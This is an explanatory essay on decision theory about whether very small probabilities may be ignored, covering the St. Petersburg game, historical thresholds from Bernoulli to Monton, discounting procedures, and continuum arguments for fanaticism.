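# Ignoring Very Small Probabilities in Decisions, and When Very Improbable Worlds Matter

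## What it means to ignore a small probability

Decision theory studies how people should choose when they do not know what their choices will lead to. Its standard advice is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. That advice becomes hard to accept when an outcome is extremely improbable but also extremely good or bad, because a large enough stake can make up for almost any improbability. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a sensible person may ignore such outcomes. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) asks how much it is reasonable to give up for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or for protection against an equally improbable disaster.

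Suppose a laboratory director thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that switching on a new machine will destroy the world. If it doesn't, the machine will produce a medical isotope that saves a hundred lives. Should the director take the one-in-a-billion chance into account when deciding whether to switch it on?

About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone comes to eight deaths on average. A director who counts this danger needs a benefit worth more than eight lives before switching on, while one who ignores it would accept any benefit. If the director also counts a hundred trillion people who might live later, the average loss rises to about 100,000 lives, far more than the isotope's benefit. Physicists have faced this problem with a real particle collider. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed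 out that one reassuring upper limit on the collider's risk, two in a hundred million, still allowed for an average of 120 deaths. He added that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The director's credence that the machine is deadly is 0.000000001. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the decision-maker. If p is the credence that the machine is deadly, then

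expected utility of switching on = (1 − p) × benefit − p × loss.

With a benefit of 100 lives and a loss of eight billion, the expected value of switching on the machine is about 100 − 8 = 92 lives, compared with 0 for leaving it off. So a director who counts only living people still switches it on, even after taking the small probability of disaster fully into account.

Value need not be proportional to the number of lives saved. Someone might instead maximize the expected square root of lives saved. That person would choose a one-in-ten chance of saving a larger group over saving a hundred people for certain only if the larger group had more than ten thousand people. For someone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved, the threshold would be one thousand.

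Credences should change with evidence. The probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of two likelihoods:

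posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7 (about 43%).

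The same arithmetic works on very small probabilities, and it changes them faster than one might expect. If a hypothesis starts at odds of one to a billion and each positive result on a test like this one triples the odds, nineteen positive results in a row bring it past even odds, since 3^19 is about 1.16 billion. This assumes that the results are independent of each other, given whether the hypothesis is true.

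A prior of exactly zero behaves differently, because zero odds multiplied by any finite number are still zero. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky makes the point with a logarithmic scale, on which evidence adds instead of multiplying. A probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is a hundred times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false adds 20, which brings the total to −20, or a probability of about 0.01. One in a billion is about −90, which enough evidence can still overcome, but zero is minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

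For this reason some Bayesians hold that nobody should give zero credence to a logically consistent claim, a norm they call regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a case that challenges this norm. Someone knows nothing about how a coin is weighted and spreads credence evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. Their credence that the chance lies in some interval then equals the interval's length. "Exactly one half" is an interval of length zero, so it gets zero credence, although a fair coin is perfectly possible. A person can therefore give zero credence to something they think possible. But further tosses will not raise that credence. After a million tosses, the credence in a narrow band around one half may be close to 1, while the credence in exactly one half is still zero. This case does not justify the director in giving zero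 credence to "This machine is deadly", because that claim is not a single point in a continuum of alternatives.

### Three directors who ignore the danger

People use the word "ignore" for at least three habits, and they have very different consequences.

One director does not believe in the danger and gives it a credence of zero. Suppose a new measurement then comes in that is a million times more likely if the machine is deadly than if it is safe. This director's credence stays at zero, and no number of further measurements would change it.

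A more careful director keeps the credence at one in a billion but leaves it out of the decision on principle, because it falls below some threshold, such as one in a million. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting. On the day of the decision, the two directors act alike. After the measurement, the first director's credence is still zero, but the careful director's has risen to one in a thousand. That is well above the threshold, so the danger now enters the calculation, with an average of eight million deaths attached. Arguments that nobody should ever be certain of anything count against the first director but not the careful one, who isn't certain of anything. The careful director instead needs a reason for acting against a credence that he or she holds.

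The director might instead include the danger in the calculation but not try to estimate its probability accurately. One in a billion is a guess, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody at the laboratory tries to improve it. Whether this is negligent depends on how close the decision is. If the benefit is a hundred lives, switching on has positive expected utility as long as the probability of disaster is below about one in 80 million, so the decision would stand even if the guess were too low by a factor of ten. If the benefit is ten lives, the limit is one in 800 million, and the decision reverses if the true probability is little more than a quarter higher than the guess. A rough estimate is enough when the decision doesn't depend on the exact probability, and one can often tell that it doesn't without knowing the exact probability. This justifies spending less effort on the estimate,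 but it doesn't justify leaving the danger out of the calculation.

### A run of heads and a mistaken theory

The probability that a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row is one half to the thirtieth power, or one in 1,073,741,824. The director's number for the machine is almost the same, but the grounds for the two numbers have little in common.

The coin's one-in-a-billion probability comes from a trusted model. Anyone who accepts that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent must accept that number, and can calculate it exactly. The machine's probability does not come from such a model, since no accepted theory implies that machines of this type destroy the world once in a billion uses. Accepted physics implies that the machine is harmless. The one in a billion is the director's credence that accepted physics is wrong in just the way that would make the machine deadly.

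The difference becomes clear when the machine is run many times. If each run has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, the probability of disaster over a billion runs is about 63%. If one in a billion is instead the credence in a theory on which the machine always destroys the world, the probability of disaster over a billion runs is still one in a billion, because the first run would destroy the world if the theory were true.

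The two kinds of smallness can also combine. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. The director has a credence of one in a million that their calculation rests on a mistake, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possible mistake then contributes one in a billion to the total, a thousand times as much as the calculation itself. When a model gives a very small probability, doubt about the model often adds far more to the total than the model's figure does. Kent made a related complaint about the published collider limits, which depended on physical assumptions whose reliability nobody had quantified.

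Doubts of this kind are hard to quantify. Before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and gave strong physical arguments that it could not. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis from which anyone could have derived such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat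 them as zero. This argument does not apply to thirty heads in a row, which has a definite probability. A defence of ignoring small probabilities may therefore succeed for doubts about theories but fail for coins, or for asteroids whose orbits astronomers have measured.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Now suppose that a detector shows a red or a green light before the director decides. It shows red with probability 99% if the machine is deadly and 1% if it is safe. The director can wait for the light and then choose, or can commit now to a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Ex ante evaluation means judging a policy by its expected utility under the prior, before any observation. With a benefit of a hundred lives and a prior of one in a billion, the four possible policies compare as follows.

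| Policy | Average lives saved | Average deaths | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on whatever the light | 100 | 8 | 92 |
| Switch on only if green | 99 | 0.08 | 98.9 |
| Switch on only if red | 1 | 7.9 | −6.9 |
| Never switch on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to switch the machine on only if the light is green. A director who waits to see the light before deciding reaches the same answer. A red light raises the credence that the machine is deadly to about one in ten million. Switching it on would then cause about 790 expected deaths and save a hundred lives, so the director leaves it off. The two answers agree because a policy's expected utility is an average of its expected utilities after each observation, so making the best choice after every observation amounts to following the best policy. A director who ignores every probability below one in a million would switch the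 machine on under a red light too. Judged ex ante, before the light is seen, that policy loses about seven more lives in expectation than the best one.

The agreement depends on updating correctly, and people are bad at judging tiny probabilities. *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Russell 2022) works out the consequences in a dialogue. It continues a thought experiment in which a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an immense number of happy days in return. Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day. He expects to meet another such stranger tomorrow, who is equally likely to be of a type that is honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ or a type that is honest with probability 10⁻²⁰, and he cannot tell the types apart. If he guesses the higher probability, the stranger will promise 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which Pascal will then value at one and a half days. Today, averaging over the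 two types, he values the same offer at only three quarters of a day, so he should plan to refuse it even though he will want to accept it tomorrow.

Oddly, he should also plan to accept if he guesses the lower figure. The stranger then has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the offer look equally good, and by his credences today, that promise is worth more than 7,500 days. Planning for one's own errors changes which offers are worth accepting, but in Russell's models there is always an offer worth accepting.

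Ex ante evaluation also means that a policy's behavior in a very improbable world affects its expected utility only by the prior probability of that world times what is at stake there. If the machine's one-in-a-billion failure wasted a million dollars instead of ending the world, the worst possible handling of it would lower the policy's expected value by a tenth of a cent. For someone facing the machine after it has failed, the same mishandling loses the full million dollars.

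Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions, however much is at stake. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, holds that every probability counts. On this view, a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain modest good, and denying this has implications that are harder to accept. A third view is that a decision procedure can be good even if it leads to bad reasoning in very improbable worlds, because the mistakes there barely reduce its ex ante expected utility.

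## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

The argument for ignoring very small probabilities began with a game of chance. One player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays the other 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The prize is $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on without limit. How much should someone pay for the chance to receive this prize?

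The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* tabulates the first ten lengths, which together add $10. The game has no maximum length, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound and the expected winnings are infinite. Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite sum to play once, even though half of all games pay $2 and seven in eight pay $8 or less.

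The game takes its name from the St. Petersburg academy, whose journal published Daniel Bernoulli's analysis of it in 1738. His cousin Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, invented the game. In a letter of 9 September 1713, the first in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Nicolaus described a version in which the players throw a die until it shows a six. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728 and said that no person of good sense would pay 20 ducats to play. In his version the prizes start at one ducat, so each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected value.

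Nicolaus's solution was to leave out the improbable cases. He wrote that they "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even though they can add a great deal to the expectation (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). In a letter of 1732 he counted the first five lengths at half a ducat each and everything from the sixth onwards as zero, which made the game worth 2½ ducats. The sixth length has a probability of 1/64. He told Cramer that nobody could determine the exact point at which a probability should count as zero, and that 1/100 hardly deserves to count as zero much more than 1/99 does (reported in Neugebauer 2010, *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*).

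Daniel Bernoulli proposed a different solution, which economics textbooks still teach. He held that an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many, and he measured the value of wealth by its logarithm. For a player with no other wealth, this makes the game worth two ducats. Nicolaus called the theory ingenious but told his cousin that it did not solve the problem, because the question was what price would be fair, not how much pleasure money gives.

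Later writers raised the stronger objection that the expected logarithm is also infinite if the prizes grow so fast that their logarithms double with each toss. The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that one can construct such a game for any measure of value without an upper limit. One can also change the prize from dollars to days of happy life, which may not lose value as they accumulate. An upper limit on value would deal with all these games, but Kosonen points out that it would also make saving some very large number of lives for certain better than saving any number, however large, with a probability just short of one.

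### How small is small enough

In work published in 1777, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon counted probabilities of about one in ten thousand or less as zero (translated in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy man of 56 does not worry that he will die within the next 24 hours. According to mortality tables, the odds against this are 10,189 to 1. If such a small chance of the worst thing does not trouble a man of mature judgment, Buffon argued, an equally small chance of anything else should not trouble him either.

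Buffon applied the rule to hopes as well as fears. He imagined a man who buys one ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand losing tickets, and suggested betting him at even odds that he would die before he won.

Daniel Bernoulli approved of Buffon's method but wrote to him in 1762 that it gave a threshold nearer one in 100,000, because the mortality tables include people who are already ill and afraid of dying. Buffon granted that the threshold might be a little smaller than one in 10,000 but said this changed none of his main conclusions. The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet later chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. He thought nobody would worry about that difference.

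These arguments assume that people need not count a risk they do not fear, and Buffon saw a difficulty with this. A man who agrees to hold money for a friend writes a note about it the same day, as if sudden death were worth considering. Buffon replied that the man acts out of honesty towards his friend, not fear. But honesty gives him a reason to write the note that day only because he might die before he can return the money.

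For money, which people care about less than life, Buffon used a limit of about one in a thousand. That leaves ten possible lengths of the St. Petersburg game, each adding half an écu to its expected value, for a total of five écus. He also had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the games paid 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91. This result gives only limited support to his figure of five, because the average tends to rise with the number of games, as longer series contain rarer and larger prizes. Neugebauer reports that when two researchers ran Buffon's 2,048-game experiment 1,000 times on a computer, the per-game averages had a mean of 9.8 écus and a median of 6.8. Buffon's result still illustrates that a person who plays about two thousand times will probably collect only a few écus per game, although the expected value is infinite.

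The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert set the threshold much higher than Buffon. He thought nobody would want to risk a fair amount of money on an outcome with a probability of 1/128 or less, however large the prize. He also claimed, more radically, that a hundred tails in a row is "metaphysically" possible but physically impossible. If 2¹⁰⁰ players each tossed a coin a hundred times, he thought he could bet without any risk that none of them would get all heads or all tails. Standard probability theory gives about an 86% chance that at least one of them would. D'Alembert was denying the probability, like the director who gives the deadly machine a credence of zero. Modern defenders instead follow Nicolaus Bernoulli, who accepted the probability but left it out of the decision.

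Neugebauer tested whether people behave as Nicolaus expected. He asked subjects what they would pay to play shortened versions of the game with different maximum prizes. They offered the same amount for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, as if they were ignoring outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less. This is evidence of how people behave, but the case for ignoring small probabilities also needs a reason to think that ignoring them is right.

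### A person lives only once

Monton offers such a reason in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, where he warns that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly and needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Suppose a healthy woman has forty years left, or about 14,600 days, and can trade them for one play of the St. Petersburg game with prizes in days of happy life. If every day counts equally, the trade has infinite expected value. But she has an even chance of being left with two days to live, and she gains only if the first thirteen tosses are all tails, which has a probability of one in 8,192.

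The usual defence of relying on averages is that, over enough repetitions, the gain per play is very likely to be close to the expected value. This is a good reason to accept a bet with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success if one can make it a million times. But the woman can make her trade only once, so no later plays will make up for a bad result. Monton therefore holds that she has good reason to avoid an act that will very probably make her life go badly, whatever its expected value.

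Kosonen describes a case in which repetition doesn't help either. Every fifty years, Satan offers Pascal a toss of a weighted coin. Heads will bring an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails will bring fifty years of torment for everyone on Earth. Pascal can accept 20 million times before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but the probability that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The prize is so large that accepting maximizes expected utility every time, yet always refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best. In cases like this, the long-run argument counts against maximizing expected utility.

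Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, far lower than Buffon's. He reached it by working backwards from the $50 he would pay for the St. Petersburg game, and he thinks other people may reasonably choose other numbers. The laboratory director's one-in-a-billion danger is about two million times more probable than Monton's threshold, so by Monton's standard the director must take it into account.

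One objection to ignoring very small probabilities is that small risks add up. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and someone with a high threshold for ignoring risks might ignore it on every trip. Monton answers that people should judge similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends his view, applies this to seat belts. The risk on one trip may be negligible, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in a hundred, so a driver should evaluate the habit of wearing a belt rather than each trip separately.

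The argument from a single life is more convincing when people choose for themselves than when they choose for others. A foundation that funds thousands of unrelated projects can expect some successes to make up for the failures, and none of them puts its existence at risk. Kosonen also doubts that a personal threshold belongs in ethics. It may be up to each person how to gamble with their own money, but it is less plausible that it's up to each person which of two outcomes is morally better.

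### Permission to ignore

In 2014, the philosopher Nicholas Smith defended the weaker claim that a rational person may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but does not have to. On his view, two people with the same credences and values could both be rational even if one refused to pay more than $20 to play the St. Petersburg game and the other offered a fortune.

Smith's argument starts from the idea of tolerance. A building plan that calls for a board 10.5 centimetres wide also allows some error, perhaps two millimetres, and a board within that range does the job perfectly well. Smith thinks that every standard for a practical activity must have some tolerance, and that decision theory is such a standard. So for any gamble there is some probability, greater than zero, below which a person can ignore outcomes and still decide fully rationally. This probability may differ between decisions.

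His view also gives a value to games that otherwise have none. In the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game, the player wins money if the first heads comes on an odd toss and loses money if it comes on an even one. The amounts are set so that games of one toss, two tosses, three tosses and so on contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. These terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but rearranging them can make the total any number. A player who keeps only the first few million terms gets the same total in every order.

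The comparison with carpentry doesn't explain why a tiny probability doesn't matter. A carpenter can give a reason for ignoring two millimetres, such as that the screws hold just as well. Smith needs a similar reason for ignoring a tiny probability, which is hard to give when counting it would change which option has the greater expected utility.

### How to leave an outcome out

Defenders also have to say what it means to ignore an outcome. Kosonen, who thinks every version has consistency problems, describes several procedures. For example, a gamble that pays $10 with probability 50%, $100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise has an ordinary expected value of $6. Suppose the threshold for ignoring probabilities is 3%.

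With naive discounting, one ignores every outcome whose own probability is below the threshold (here, the $100 outcome). The remaining probabilities add up to 99%, so one divides each by 0.99 to make them total 100%. The gamble is then worth 0.5 ÷ 0.99 × $10, or $5.05.

But the answer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 56-year-old's chance of dying today is the sum of his chances of dying in each second of the day, and each of those is only about one in 880 million. Counting outcomes as the same when the person is indifferent between them doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a ticket has a hundred possible prizes, from $1,000,000 to $1,000,099, each with a probability of 0.1%. The owner prefers every extra dollar, so each prize is a different outcome. With a threshold of 1%, naive discounting makes the ticket worthless, although it has a 10% chance of winning at least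 a million dollars.

Stochastic discounting uses the probability of getting at least a given amount, starting with the smallest gain and working upwards. In the first gamble, the chance of at least $10 is 51%, which contributes 0.51 × $10 = $5.10. The next step would add another $90 with a probability of 1%. That is below the 3% threshold, so the calculation stops there. Winning $100 therefore counts as winning $10, and the gamble is worth $5.10. The method treats losses the same way, working downwards from zero, and adds the two results. Under this method, the ticket with a hundred prizes is worth about $100,000.

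This procedure needs a zero point, and the choice of zero can change the decision. In one of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 2%, and a person can take either $1 for certain or a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. If zero is the person's present position, the loss is ignored and the gamble is worth $9.90, which is more than the certain $1. If the person has $2,000 and zero means having no money at all, losing $1,000 would still leave a positive sum, so the loss is counted. The gamble is then worth just under $2,000, which is less than the $2,001 the person would have after taking the dollar.

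Tail discounting needs no zero point. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. In the first gamble, the top 3% is the 1% chance of $100 plus two percentage points of the chance of $10. The bottom 3% is part of the chance of nothing. Removing both leaves a 48% chance of $10 out of a total of 94%, which is worth $5.11. By the same method, the ticket with a hundred prizes is worth about $92,000.

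In the St. Petersburg game, the probability that the first heads comes on toss 99 is 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰. That is above a threshold of one in 10³⁰, but the probability for toss 100, about 0.8 in 10³⁰, is below it. A naive discounter with this threshold therefore counts only the first 99 possible lengths of the game. Each adds one dollar to the expected value, so the discounter values the game at $99. Dividing by the total probability of the lengths kept barely changes this value.

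The other procedures give almost the same figure. Stochastic discounting gives $101. The chance of winning at least 2¹⁰⁰ dollars is twice the chance of winning exactly that amount, which puts it above the threshold, so a stochastic discounter also counts the game that pays exactly 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. All longer games then count as if they paid the same amount, which adds another dollar. Tail discounting gives about $99.73.

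With the naive procedure, the historical thresholds produce the following prices for the game with prizes of 2ⁿ dollars.

| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 64 | $5 |
| D'Alembert | 1 in 128 | $6 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |
| Worked example above | 1 in 10³⁰ | $99 |

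Halving the threshold adds only one dollar, so two people whose thresholds differ by a factor of a billion disagree by about $30. Critics who call the choice of threshold arbitrary therefore have a weaker case here than with a single large danger. Buffon would leave the director's machine out of the calculation, while Monton would count all eight deaths it causes on average.

### When the evidence is too coarse

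A second defence of ignoring small probabilities starts from the fact that people seldom know them exactly. Evidence has a limited resolution, much like a kitchen scale that shows whole grams and reads zero for both a pinch of saffron and half a pinch. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. For very remote possibilities, people may not have enough evidence to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

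Monton also uses this argument. He calls such probabilities amorphous. Nobody can think through the countless remote possibilities and give each a precise number, so he concludes that it is best to treat their probabilities as zero.

The laboratory director's problem shows what can go wrong when we don't ignore very small probabilities. Suppose the director counts the hundred trillion future people, and guesses that the machine has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. The director also guesses a 1.2 in a billion chance that research with the isotope will one day prevent a disaster that would have killed everyone. The difference of 0.2 in a billion comes to 20,000 lives in favour of switching on. Swapping the two guesses would make it 20,000 lives against. No available evidence separates 1.0 from 1.2 in a billion, so the decision would depend on noise in the guesses and hardly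 at all on the hundred patients whom the isotope will certainly save.

Monton adds that people should prefer life-changing decisions that they would not question if their probabilities changed very slightly. If the director ignores both remote possibilities, the choice depends on the hundred patients and passes this test.

A critic can reply that an unknown probability is not the same as a probability of zero. Suppose the director knows only that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion. Spreading credence evenly over that range gives an average of 0.5 in a billion. Spreading it evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁹ gives about 0.04 in a billion. With a hundred trillion lives at stake, these averages imply 50,000 and about 4,000 expected deaths. The evidence may not settle which estimate is right, but both are much larger than the isotope's benefit.

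The epistemic argument is therefore strongest when remote possibilities lie on both sides and nobody can tell which side outweighs the other, and weak when a mistake in one direction would be much worse. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a missile's chance of stopping it is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Overestimating that chance wastes a missile, while underestimating it could mean giving up a chance to save everyone. Someone who accepts the epistemic argument can still favor using one of the higher figures. The director who knows of a way the machine could cause a disaster, but of no comparable way it could prevent one, is in a similar position.

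This defence also changes what a threshold is. In the argument from a single life, the threshold reflects how much weight a person wants to give to remote chances. Learning more about coins or colliders gives no reason to move it, and two people with the same evidence may set it differently. In the epistemic argument, the threshold is the point below which the evidence no longer distinguishes one probability from another. Better measurements lower it, and people with the same evidence should roughly agree about where it is, though they still have to judge how clearly the evidence must separate two probabilities before they act on the difference.

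The epistemic argument does not solve the original St. Petersburg game, since every run of a fair coin has a definite probability. But it applies to real offers of the game because, as Buffon pointed out, no real banker could pay the largest prizes. The probability of receiving 2¹⁰⁰ dollars also depends on the banker's wealth and honesty, and players' evidence about those is much less precise than their evidence about the coin.

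## The case for counting every probability

Anyone who maximizes expected value has to count every probability, but people who ignore small probabilities don't accept that they should maximize expected value. A better argument against them starts from judgements they are likely to share. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman with a ticket that is certain to give her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and she makes 50,000 such trades in an hour.

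| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 20,713 | 10²⁰'⁷¹³ | just under 1 in a billion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5.3 sextillion |

The last ticket works with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻²², so the woman will almost certainly die that night. Yet it is hard to say which trade she should have refused, since each one gave her ten times as many years for a very slightly higher risk. If every trade was an improvement and "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the certain year she started with.

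Philosophers call this a continuum argument, and it works with steps of any size. Someone who thinks 0.1% is too much to lose in one trade can lose a millionth of the chance each time. It then takes about 20.7 million trades, instead of 20,713, to bring the chance below one in a billion. The conclusion is fanaticism, the view that any sure modest good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently great good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) points out that fanaticism is much weaker than the rule of maximizing expected value, so one can accept fanaticism and reject the rule.

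### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that everyone must accept one of three uncomfortable positions. A reckless person accepts the conclusion and would give up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a great enough one. A timid person refuses some trade along the way, however large the prize. A person with non-transitive preferences approves of every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

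Non-transitive preferences have their own problem. If the woman also prefers the first ticket to the last, she would pay a little to swap back, and the devil could then start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside and focus on the other two.

The most familiar way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose the utility of n extra years is n ÷ (n + 100). Ten years then have a utility of about 0.09, a hundred years have a utility of 0.5, and no number of years has a utility as high as 1. A woman with this utility function makes five trades, which give her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and an expected utility of 0.994016. The sixth trade would lower her chance to 99.4015%, so her expected utility would be less than 0.994015 however many years the devil offered, and she should refuse.

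This may seem reasonable, as 100,000 years is already a great deal, but timid people must sometimes take the same attitude to prizes they will probably not win. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might say that a 9.9% chance of saving people is never better, however many it would save. Beckstead and Thomas answer with another series of small steps. Suppose the winning ticket instead starts a machine that saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time, which is clearly better than always saving 1,000. The next machine saves 100,000 or 998, and the one after that a million or 997. The thousandth machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people or nobody, so the raffle now offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Each step saves at most one fewer person, and only with a probability of 0.1%.

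An upper limit on utility also leads to extreme caution where no probability is small. Suppose that ten billion happy years come very close to the limit, and that a person will get those years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Someone offers to raise the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ happy years if the person accepts one more second of misery on tails. If ten billion years are close enough to the limit, the person should refuse, because the extra years add almost no utility. A defender of bounded utility can set the limit much higher, but the same problem then arises with larger numbers.

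### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The formula above illustrates another difficulty, which is that the right choice can depend on how many people lived good lives in the distant past, even though nobody can affect that now. Suppose the formula applies to the total number of good lives the world ever contains, and the choice is between saving 60 people for certain and an even chance of saving 200. If there are no other good lives, the sure option has an expected utility of 0.375 and the gamble 0.333, so the sure option is better. If 1,000 people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, the sure option adds 0.0047 to expected utility and the gamble adds 0.0070, so the gamble is better.

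Wilkinson considers this absurd. One can avoid it by accepting that adding the same value to every outcome never changes which option is better. But he proves that someone who accepts this principle and still rejects fanaticism will have a subtler version of the problem. Their choice can still depend on their uncertainty about what happened in Egypt, even though it no longer depends on what actually happened there.

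Suppose someone thinks that saving one person for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people. Suppose they are also extremely uncertain how much good the ancient world contained. For some patterns of uncertainty, if the long shot's prize is large enough, the long shot is more likely than the sure rescue to reach any given total amount of good. Almost everyone agrees that an option with this property is better, so the person must now prefer the long shot.

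To show how strange this is, Wilkinson supposes that the uncertainty is about the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. The person could study it for years until no uncertainty was left. Whatever they found, the long shot would then no longer be better than the sure rescue. The person knows this in advance, but must keep preferring the long shot unless they do the research.

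These examples require a very wide spread of uncertainty. In the cases Wilkinson describes, the spread must be at least as large as the sure benefit divided by the probability of the long shot, which is a billion lives here. Very high and very low totals must also remain fairly probable. The objection applies only to people who care about the total value of the world. Someone deciding how to use their own remaining years can reasonably ignore what happened in Egypt.

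Wilkinson has another argument that does not involve remote events. Suppose that no prize with a one-in-a-billion chance is better than saving ten people for certain. If some such prize is better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying both the prize and the number of people saved by ten reverses the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If no such prize is better than even the slightest sure benefit, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that a trivial benefit at the higher probability would be at least as good as any prize at the lower one. People with bounded utility accept the reversal, and people who ignore probabilities below a fixed threshold accept the sudden break between nearby probabilities. Wilkinson thinks both are harder to believe than fanaticism.

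### The same chance for every person

Another argument is based on each person's chance of benefiting. Suppose a billion people are in danger, divided into a million groups of a thousand. One rescue plan picks a group at random and saves everyone in it. A second plan has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all billion people and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of rescue under either plan. If only each person's prospects matter, the two plans are equally good.

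But the plan that picks a group is certain to save a thousand people, so it is better than saving 900 for certain. The all-or-nothing plan must then also be better than saving 900 for certain. With more groups, the same reasoning works for any probability, however small, so it leads to fanaticism without any assumption about how to weigh risks.

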